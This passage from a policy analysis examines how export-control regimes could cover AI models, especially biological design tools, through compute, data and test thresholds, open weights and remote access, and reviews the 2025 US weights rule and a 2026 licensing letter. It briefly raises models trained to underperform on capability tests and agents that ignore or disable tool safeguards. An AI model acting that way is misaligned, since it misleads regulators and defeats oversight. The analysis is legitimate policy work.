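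The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies a two-stage test. The first stage catches software if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the listed performance, or if it is for use in or with a listed item. The second releases that software if the developer made it for general purposes, without knowing of a particular product or type of product it would serve. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal and could in principle trigger an explosive charge, but is not specially designed for detonation because its range is short and its coding is simple. A chatbot's developer could probably use the general-purpose release if it kept marketing plans, contracts or similar documents from the time of development as proof.

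The missile regime also has two broader phrases. "Capable of" covers anything suitable for a purpose, whether or not anyone intended that purpose. In the regime's example, any memory circuit built to military specifications is capable of operating in a guidance system. Applied to AI, the phrase could cover most large chatbots. "Designed or modified" covers items made fit for a particular application, even if they have others. It would suit AI better, because the regime describes modified software as software intentionally changed to fit a specified purpose. That fairly describes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data.

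Drafters could avoid some of these problems by listing the model itself as a product, instead of treating it as information about another product. They would then have to choose what to measure.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. For most large models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

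Here *N* is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, or small pieces of data, that the model processes. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own records, and a cloud company can estimate it from the chips a customer rents. An official who has only the weights cannot calculate it, because the file doesn't show how much data the developer used. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that BIS considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance when it set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for closed model weights in January 2025. A machine running at 200 petaflops, the minimum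 for a supercomputer under the American legal definition, would need almost 16 years to perform that many operations. AI developers use much larger clusters and less precise arithmetic to finish within months.

The table applies the threshold to two general-purpose models and one biological design tool, Evo 2. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says Evo 2 can support biological design at the scale of whole genomes. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners have published Evo 2's weights.

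| Model | Parameters | Training data | Operations | Compared with 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 38%, not caught |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | Not published | Not published | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Five times the threshold, caught |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | 40 billion | About 9.3 trillion DNA letters | About 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2%, not caught |

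Meta published its own total. The figure for Evo 2 comes from applying the formula to numbers its developers published, and the figure for Grok 4 is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. An exporter would have exact records, but outsiders checking a leading developer's claim would often have only estimates.

The compute threshold covers Grok 4 because of the model's size, regardless of what information it can provide about pathogens. Evo 2 falls below the threshold by a factor of about 45, even though it was built to work with genomes. Evo 2 is not necessarily the more dangerous model, since its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of the training data as a precaution. Including those viruses would have increased the potential for misuse but barely changed the compute, so a compute threshold would treat both versions the same way.

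Lowering the threshold to catch Evo 2 would also catch many ordinary chatbots. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly three times as many as Evo 2. A separate threshold for biological models works better. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Evo 2 used about 22 times that many, but smaller protein tools such as AlphaFold2 fall well below the threshold.

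Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that rate continued for the three years that a Wassenaar proposal can take, a developer could match a model trained today with 10<sup>26</sup> operations using about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial models would grow past the threshold. A developer could also stay below it by splitting training into stages and reporting each separately, unless the entry required exporters to add up the compute from all stages.

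### Parameter count and training data

Parameter count is the easiest figure for an official to verify, because anyone who has the weights can count them. The file size also gives a rough count. The largest version of Evo 2 takes up about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which implies about 40 billion parameters. But the count is a poor measure of danger. Llama 3.1 405B has ten times as many parameters as Evo 2 but, unlike Evo 2, was not built to design genomes. A developer can also train a smaller model for longer to get similar performance, so a limit on parameters would become less useful as methods improved. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so an entry would have to specify whether exporters should count all of them.

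Training data is closer to the source of the risk. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) asks governments to consider limiting open access to the weights of certain models trained on large volumes of sensitive biological data. INHR, a Geneva organisation, drew on a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, and universities in Russia and China endorsed the document. That does not commit their governments, but it suggests that political rivals could discuss a test based on training data.

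To apply a test based on training data, an official would need access to the developer's records and perhaps an audit, since nobody can reliably reconstruct a training set from the weights. A developer could also avoid the test by omitting the sensitive sequences and leaving customers to add them through fine-tuning. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* points out that three large public databases, including GenBank in the United States, already hold viral genomes. The test would go out of date slowly, though, if it referred to the Australia Group's list of pathogens, which the group's members already maintain.

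The test would also need to limit which general-purpose models it covers. Developers train these models on text that includes biology papers, so an entry that covered any model trained on biological data would cover nearly all of them. INHR defines a biological AI model by its purpose as well as its data, as one trained on biological data for tasks in the life sciences.

### Test results and intended purpose

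Performance tests measure the danger most directly. An export entry could require a licence for any model that scores above a set level on an agreed test of how much it helps with weapons development. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds are already based on capability, and INHR favours capability-based thresholds for standards on safety testing.

Few exporters could run such a test, and a customs officer could not, so a government laboratory would probably have to test the model and issue a certificate. Even then, the score would depend on the instructions, software tools and time that the testers gave the model. A developer hoping to avoid a licence could put little effort into its own tests, or train the model to do badly on the questions it expected to face. Testers would also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. They should probably switch them off if the developer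 is exporting the weights, because the recipient may be able to remove the safeguards.

Publishing the test would help exporters classify their products, but it would also help them game the result. If the test were secret, a company would not know whether its model needed a licence until the testing laboratory replied. Some realistic tests are also unsafe. INHR warns against checking a model's designs in a laboratory when this could create a dangerous organism, and suggests safe substitute experiments. These are sensible, but a pass on a harmless substitute is weaker evidence about a real pathogen.

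Members would have to replace the test as models improved. An expiry date would force them to review it, though at least one Wassenaar entry with such a date could be renewed only by unanimous consent.

It is easier to establish what a model is for. Officials can look at the developer's contracts, advertising and design documents, and a model's intended purpose does not change when chips get faster. But a developer can describe almost any pathogen model as a tool for vaccine research, often truthfully. A purpose test also leaves out a chatbot that turns out to be good at something its developer never planned.

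### A draft entry for biological design tools

Purpose, data and performance are each weak alone, but drafters could use them in sequence. An entry for the Australia Group's biological list might read as follows:

> This entry covers model weights, and software containing them, designed or modified to generate genetic or protein sequences, if the model meets two conditions. First, the developer, or anyone who later modified the model, trained it on genetic sequences from agents on this list. Second, without safeguards, the model reaches the level set in the members' reference test for designing changes that would make a listed agent spread more easily, cause more severe disease, or resist vaccines or treatment. The entry does not cover models that can only detect, classify or screen sequences; models in the public domain; individual results from a model, unless another entry covers them;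 or transfers needed to report, study or repair dangerous behaviour, or to test safeguards. The entry expires after two years unless the members renew it.

The text names model weights to settle whether they count as software. The phrase "designed or modified" comes from the missile regime and allows for legitimate uses. Condition (a) is an easy first check. A company whose model designs enzymes for detergents doesn't have to submit it for testing. Condition (b) excludes models that were trained on data about a listed virus but can't do anything harmful with it.

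Public-domain models are exempt, like other published software, so the entry would not cover Evo 2. Evo 2 might not meet condition (a) for viruses either, given what its developers left out of its training data, though the Australia Group also lists bacteria. The entry would not cover general-purpose chatbots unless someone modified one to generate sequences.

### The draft in three cases

Suppose a Danish company has trained a private model on a listed virus to design vaccines that will still work after the virus mutates. The model meets condition (a), and it may meet condition (b) because predicting how a virus could escape a vaccine helps both vaccine makers and anyone trying to defeat the vaccine. Under this entry, the company needs a licence to send the weights to its Brazilian research partner, but not to use the model in Denmark or to send a finished vaccine sequence to a factory in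 Brazil.

A licensing delay could be harmful during an outbreak. The Belfer Center describes how the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is working on using AI to help make mRNA vaccines in the affected regions. AI that only adjusts production machinery would not fall under the entry, but a model that redesigns the vaccine for a new strain might. Officials could reduce delays by approving named research partners in advance. Wassenaar's members exempt equipment specially designed for medical use even if it contains a listed item, but a full medical exemption for AI models would be riskier than advance approval because vaccine research is the cover story a germ-weapons programme would be most likely to choose.

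The entry is harder for a cloud provider to apply. Suppose an American company rents chips to the local subsidiary of a foreign firm, and the subsidiary trains a biological model and sends the weights to its parent. The provider can see how many chips the customer uses. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run the size of Evo 2's would occupy 2,000 of them for about a month. But the provider normally cannot see whether the training data include listed viruses, and it has no test result for the model. It would have to ask the customer for this information to apply the entry, though it could apply a compute threshold without asking.

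The entry would therefore have to make clear that the customer, who sends the weights, needs the licence. This would be different if the provider trained the model itself and handed it over. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes a warning sign that BIS gave cloud companies for a similar situation, in which a provider trains an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and transfers the weights to it. Drafters of a biological entry could add similar guidance, such as asking customers to declare any use of listed sequences.

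Suppose a state weapons programme asks the Danish company for its model, using a university as a front. The company has to apply for a licence, and officials can check the university against intelligence that the company doesn't have. They may refuse the sale, or at least delay it. The entry is most useful in this case. But the programme could instead download an exempt model, obtain viral sequences from a public database and do the remaining training itself, and no exporter would then apply for a licence. The entry's value therefore depends on how much better the company's finished, private model is than what the programme could build.

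### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with the original training. Suppose a weapons programme trains a model of Evo 2's size on another billion DNA letters, enough for more than 30,000 viral genomes of 30,000 letters each. By the formula, this takes 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about one nine-thousandth of the original training. Adding that to the total would not bring the model noticeably closer to any compute threshold.

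The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that fine-tuning may partly restore abilities that developers removed by filtering the training data. Condition (a) of the draft would cover the resulting model if someone exported it. But a foreign weapons programme that fine-tunes a model in its own country exports nothing, so officials would have to stop the original weights from leaving. They would then have to list models based on what a buyer could turn them into, and the category would quickly grow to include many of the models used in ordinary biology.

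In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong model and trains a smaller one to imitate them. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. That is one two-thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, even if the strong model is far above it. The smaller model is usually weaker overall, but a weapons programme might need only one narrow skill.

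The draft's third exemption also leaves a gap for distillation. It lets a vaccine company send a single sequence abroad, but the same wording would let somebody send a million sequences as training data. Drafters could limit the exemption to results that the recipient will not use to train another model. They could also extend condition (a) to models trained on the output of a listed one. Both changes would restrain honest exporters but would be hard to enforce, because officials can't tell from a file of sequences what the recipient will do with it, and can rarely prove from a finished model where its training data came from.

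### Agents that operate separate tools

A capability can also come from combining items that would not need a licence individually. A user might connect a general-purpose agent from an American company to several published biological tools. The agent chooses a suitable tool, prepares the input, reads the output and passes it to the next tool, so the user can do work that would otherwise have taken a specialist. Yet the agent was not designed to generate sequences, and the tools may be exempt or fall below the reference level.

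The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND evaluation from June 2026 which found that agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level. The forum expects agents to manage longer projects soon, including work in automated laboratories. It calls its findings preliminary and relies heavily on the views of experts, many of them from its member companies. Still, its argument depends only on agents making existing tools easier to use, not on a large advance in biology.

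Agents could also weaken a control on the tools themselves. The forum says they may become able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. A second RAND study it cites suggests that a tool's built-in safeguards are unlikely to be enough on their own, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

Export law can deal with combinations that are sold together. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a "system" broadly enough to include separate pieces of software that work together to perform a function. Drafters could therefore list an agent sold with biological tools already connected, and members could test the whole package. INHR recommends testing models together with the robots and software around them. But if the customer downloads the parts from different suppliers and then connects them, no single exporter has supplied the dangerous combination,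 and each supplier's product could be below the threshold.

### Catch-all controls instead of a list entry

A catch-all control avoids most of these problems of definition. The duty to get a licence depends on what the exporter knows about the recipient, so the exporter does not have to count operations or run a biological test. The control can apply whether the model is large, small, fine-tuned or part of a longer chain of tools.

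The approach works best when there are few customers and each signs a contract. A company that licenses a private protein model to 40 laboratories can ask what they work on, check who owns them and recheck any that request unusual changes. Its government can warn it about a particular buyer. The model might not need to be on a control list, though listing it would make it harder for the company to claim that it saw no reason to ask about its customers.

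A chatbot company would find it much harder to tell which users work for weapons programmes. Suppose it has 10 million accounts, ten of which belong to such people. A monitoring system that detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others would still produce about 10,000 false alarms. Staff could investigate the flagged accounts, but many honest researchers ask similar questions, and a competent programme would use a front company, a borrowed account or several providers. Unless the law requires suppliers to investigate, a rule that applies only when they actually know about the weapons work may reward those that collect little information about their users.

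The government can supply the missing knowledge by telling a company that it needs a licence, which is meant to avoid having to define the dangerous item. The Commerce Department did this in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, relying partly on a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown recounts on Mondaq that the rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign person in the world. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

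The firm suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, the agency could publish them under 0Y521, a temporary American category for items not yet on the main list. Developers would then know in advance which models were likely to need a licence, and officials could try out a definition on real products before proposing it to a regime.

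## Published weights and remote access

Even a well-drafted entry would not cover two common ways for a foreign user to get help from an AI model. A developer can publish the weights, and published software and technology are generally exempt from export control. A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let people abroad send questions to the model. American officials did not treat such remote use as an export until June 2026, when the Commerce Department took the view that it is one.

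### The exemptions for published work and basic research

All four regimes exempt software and technology "in the public domain", which means that the item has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so a rocketry textbook is exempt even if it is under copyright. The regimes also exempt basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not for a specific practical purpose.

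The EU's dual-use regulation uses the same definitions, but American law words them differently. Section 734.7 of the US export regulations excludes "published" software and technology from the rules, and posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. For research, the American test depends on openness instead of purpose. It exempts results that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. A university that builds a protein model to help make vaccines has a practical aim, so its work might fail the European test but pass the American one.

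The Dutch government applied the European test strictly in 2012, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the journal *Science* a paper on how he had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. He got the licence but challenged the requirement. A court ruled against him in 2013, finding that the work had a practical aim and went beyond what was already public. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question. On the lower court's reading, the first upload of a listed AI model could need a licence, although anyone who later downloaded the file could pass it on freely.

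### Why open weights fall outside control

No regime lists general-purpose AI models, and the exemption would probably protect open-weight models even if one did. The United States adopted a control on model weights in January 2025, but BIS limited it to "closed-weight" models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the line that excluded any model "published" in the sense of section 734.7. BIS formally rescinded the whole framework in November 2026, after not enforcing it for 18 months.

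A developer qualifies for the exemption by how it distributes the weights, regardless of what the model can do. A model sent only to researchers the developer has vetted is not published. The licence could also matter in borderline cases. According to the National Law Review, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets recipients do almost anything with the files. Meta's Llama licences forbid certain uses, so a lawyer could at least argue about whether Meta has restricted the models' dissemination.

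The exemption for public-domain models creates a bad incentive. A laboratory that shares a listed genome model with one trusted partner in Kenya would need a licence, but a laboratory that posts the same file publicly might not. The draft entry for biological design tools in the previous section has this flaw because it keeps the exemption.

### Removing the exemption

To cover open weights, regime members would have to agree that a particular entry applies even to published items. American law has two precedents. In the 1990s, officials excluded encryption from the exemption for published items. Since 2020, the export regulations have covered gun-making files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine, even after someone posts them online. A similar clause could cover the weights of any model that reaches an agreed level of danger.

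The clause would have to take effect before a model's release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall weights after publication and that users can bypass the safeguards by fine-tuning. Governments would therefore need to test a model before its weights were published, and they could do nothing about models already in circulation. The clause would also bind only developers in countries that adopted it, and Chinese companies supply many of the leading open models.

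### The free-speech objection

US courts are more hostile to prior restraints, which require people to get permission before publishing, than to almost any other limit on speech. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the exemption for published software as an expression of First Amendment values.

The free-speech objection to export controls is weaker for model weights than for the encryption source code in Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit. Programmers read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. The objection still has some merit, because researchers study weights with software, and publishing them lets others check scientific claims.

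Courts have also allowed limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting it because the order targeted the program's function. A government could make the same argument about weights that help design a pathogen, and would have a stronger reason than the film studios had in the DVD case.

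The closest weapons case dates from 1979, when a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. A narrow ban on releasing the most dangerous weights might therefore survive in court, but would be of little use once someone abroad had posted an equivalent model.

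### Open models as a defence

Supporters of open models say controls would also weaken defenders. For example, a public-health laboratory can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data abroad, and retrain it to spot engineered sequences. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely, and for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* also opposes export controls on open models.

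Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some of them have an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a middle position. It calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should have the same duties to reduce risk as everyone else.

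The defensive argument is more convincing for computer security than for biology. A company can repair a software flaw within days of finding it, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop at best, and people then have to receive it. The argument is a good reason to leave most open models unrestricted, since they pose no special biological risk, but it is a weaker reason to publish a model trained on data about dangerous viruses.

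Controls on information can hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that American rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. Requiring safety testers to get a licence before they report a model's dangerous answers to its foreign developer could have that effect.

### Three American opinions on the cloud

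The American position on remote access comes from three letters in which BIS answered questions from companies. The first, BIS (2009), concerned firms that rented out computing capacity for storing data or running "pre-determined programs using data provided by the customer". BIS replied that the regulations did not cover this service, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

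A provider could still export something while providing the service. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) gives the examples of sending controlled software abroad to make the service work, or sending a controlled manual that explains how to use it. Customers remained responsible for their own data. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) observes that the opinions put the burden of compliance on the user, not the provider.

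The second letter, from January 2011, dealt with deemed exports. Burns (2013) said in a lecture that, under the letter, a cloud company's foreign technical staff cause no deemed-export problem, because the company is not the exporter of what its customers store. In *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), Export Law Blog wrote that BIS had again failed to settle the matter.

The third letter addressed the situation most like today's chatbots. In September 2014 somebody asked the Bureau of Industry and Security about online shops whose customers use an application and all its features in the cloud, without downloading it. According to DeButts (2014), the Bureau answered that letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud does not export the software to that person.

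A chatbot subscriber is in much the same position. She uses the program without receiving a copy, and her prompt is the data it processes. The comparison is weaker for the output, since an accounting program rearranges figures the customer already had, while a model's answer may contain information that is new to her. The opinions are also narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine stressed that each one is limited to the facts of the request and gives only BIS's view.

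### The contrary reading of June 2026

In its letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated remote access by a foreign person as a "release" of the model that needed a licence. Mayer Brown notes on Mondaq that the three opinions were still on the BIS website at the time.

The Harvard Law Review essay doubts the letter's reading. A deemed export to a foreigner inside the United States requires the release of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. A subscriber sees a model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. If giving a subscriber answers is not a release, Commerce had no power to stop foreign nationals in the country from using the models.

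Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to transfer. The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy applies only to users inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Distillation may also be far easier than reconstructing a large program by hand.

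The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might claim the exemption for published software. This argument seems less promising, because the company's customers could use the models but not obtain them or pass them on.

Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible. Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that individual answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the argument about release, since the answer plainly reaches the user. But the letter required a licence for whole models and named no such items, so the letter would be hard to defend on this ground. The theory is better suited than the letter to limiting weapons uplift, because it would not restrict harmless answers.

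An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. congressional bill, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote use of controlled items. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach a controlled item from a different location. The commerce secretary would have to determine that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. A French student in Boston who used a server in Virginia could fall within the definition, since it does not require the user to be abroad.

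Under the bill, Commerce would have to write rules before any licence requirement applied. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. For hosted AI, officials would also have to establish that the model is an item under their jurisdiction, which Mayer Brown calls a novel claim.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' page on the bill. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills, on chips and chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If the Senate does not pass the Remote Access Security Act before this Congress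 ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle a dispute over whether it already exists. BIS supported the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

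### The November rule on rented chips

BIS issued a rule on remote access to computing power without waiting for Congress to act on chips. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes.

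The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. A data centre whose chips are already installed also needs permission before it starts serving such customers on that scale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

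BIS tied the duty to chips that had crossed a border, which partly avoids the question whether a computing service is an export. WilmerHale still sees a significant exception to the 2009 opinion and doubts whether BIS has the authority for all of it. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies through third countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) treats that claim with open disbelief.

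The rule may apply to some hosted models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that it covers remote access used to train or supply models for companies in the listed countries. But a single scientist with a chatbot subscription uses far fewer than 760 chips, and the rule does not depend on what anyone asks a model.

### Europe and help as a service

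The regimes leave each member to define "export" in its own law. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. A company that puts controlled drawings on a server open to customers outside the EU is clearly exporting them, but it is less clear that letting those customers use a program that stays on the server counts as an export. National authorities apply the regulation, and Brockmann found that members of the Australia Group differ on cloud services. There appears to be no EU-wide ruling on hosted AI models.

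European officials can also use the regulation's separate controls on technical assistance, which cover advice given electronically. A company needs permission to provide assistance related to a listed item if its government has told it that the item may be used for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. If the company already knows this, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Public-domain information and basic scientific research are exempt from these controls too.

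Under a similar rule, US citizens and companies need a licence to support the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or of missiles, in many foreign countries, even if they export nothing. An American AI company that knowingly served a foreign biological weapons laboratory could therefore break the law whether or not remote access counts as an export. But the rule, like a catch-all control, depends on what the company knows.

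### One question from abroad

A biochemist in Nairobi subscribes to a chatbot that runs on servers in Virginia, and asks how to improve the yield of a toxin on the Australia Group's list. The possible exports are these:

| Stage | What moves | Would it be an export? | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives him access | Nothing except permission to use the model | Yes on the reading of June 2026, no on that of 2014 | Company |
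| He sends the question | His text and any laboratory data he attaches | Only if Kenyan law controls the data | User |
| The model runs | Nothing, unless the company copies the weights to a data centre abroad | Yes for copied weights, if a list covers them | Company |
| A foreign engineer in Virginia maintains the system | Perhaps the weights, if she can open them | Possibly a deemed export, if a list covers the weights | Company |
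| The answer arrives | Text, or a program the model has written | Yes if it contains controlled, unpublished technology or listed software | Company |
| He trains a small model on many answers | Nothing further crosses the border | Not unless he sends the new model abroad | User |

The model's answer is the stage that matters most for weapons uplift, and the only one that existing list entries might already cover. The company would have to judge the answer's legal status in the seconds before sending it. No licensing office works that fast, so in practice the company would have to block the answer. Developers' safety classifiers already block many dangerous requests, but they test for danger, not for whether an answer is published or relates to a listed item.

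If the biochemist downloads an open-weight model and runs it in Nairobi, none of the stages in the table applies, because no company sees his question and no answer crosses a border.

### Where controls on open-weight models can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Existing law has several chokepoints that could be used.

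Training a leading open model takes thousands of chips, and governments can attach conditions when they license the hardware. When the US Commerce Department loosened its policy on some chip exports to China in January 2026, it required cloud companies to commit not to transfer model weights trained on those chips, the National Law Review reports. But chip controls do little about a model that already exists. The largest version of Evo 2, for example, can run on one or two data-centre chips.

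Governments could also restrict the hosting of open models. Many people use these models through a company's servers because the largest models need expensive hardware. The Trump administration has reportedly considered an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Such an order could inconvenience a novice who wanted help with a weapon, but it would not affect a state programme that ran the models on its own machines.

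For biological and chemical weapons, export controls are probably still most dependable when applied to laboratory materials and equipment. A person with an open-weight model has to obtain or make a pathogen and needs equipment to grow it. The Australia Group's controls on agents, synthesizers and fermenters apply to those purchases from abroad no matter which model the buyer used.

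## The first national export controls on AI models

The Australia Group's entry on synthesizer software began as a draft in American law, so the other members had a finished text to judge. Governments that want a regime to control AI models could likewise start from three national measures. The United States issued a rule on model weights in January 2025 and ordered one company, Anthropic, to obtain licences in June 2026, but it has since withdrawn both measures. China proposed a set of AI entries in October 2026. It appears not to have adopted them yet, although exporters there already have to register some transfers.

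### The American rule on model weights

BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before President Biden left office. Most of the framework concerned chips, but the National Law Review notes that it also controlled models directly. A new list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The licence requirement was worldwide, and officials would have presumed refusal for countries outside a short list of allies. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes exceptions for close allies, stricter limits for China and embargoed countries, and a 120-day grace period from 13 January.

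The rule also applied to weights from other countries if the developer had trained the model in a facility built around American AI chips. For example, an Indian company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a client in Brazil, even if it had used its own staff and data. Most advanced developers outside China depend on such chips, so the United States could have controlled much of the world's supply of advanced models without persuading any export-control regime to act.

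American developers of closed models mostly sell access and keep the weights on servers they control. The entry would therefore have affected where they could put those servers more than whom they could serve. For example, a company that wanted to serve Indian customers from a data centre in India would have needed a licence to copy the weights there. Open-weight models were exempt.

Weapons were one of the stated reasons for the framework. The White House said in its fact sheet that powerful AI in the wrong hands could enable the development of weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations and aid mass surveillance. The entry itself used compute as its only criterion.

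In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with the framework, BIS under the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS argued that enforcement would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with the many countries the rule placed in a lower tier. But the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The National Law Review warned that summer that officials could start enforcing the weights entry again without notice.

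Enforcement of the entry on model weights never began, so other governments have no licensing record from which to learn how many developers would have applied, how long officials would have taken to decide, or whether officials could have checked the compute figures.

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Within days, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way past the safeguards. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a 24-hour scramble followed.

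On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg reported its contents.

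BIS calls such a document an "is-informed" letter because it informs one exporter that a licence is necessary. The agency had used one in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China without a licence. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its filing with the securities regulator is the only public record of that letter. Officials can use a letter in an emergency because it takes effect at once and needs no public comment, but other companies have to guess what the government considers dangerous.

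Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains why nationality is hard to check. Many requests reach a model through other companies' software, such as a sales platform or a programming tool, without anyone logging in to Anthropic. A Canadian programmer at a bank in Boston might have used Fable 5 through such a tool without knowing it. To cut off only some users, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship of the person behind every request. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

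According to Anthropic, officials worried that users could get around the limits on cyber tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company described the problem as narrow and said that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Chemical and biological weapons do not appear in the public accounts of why Commerce acted, although Anthropic had raised concerns about both in its system card three days earlier.

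### The legal grounds and the lawsuit

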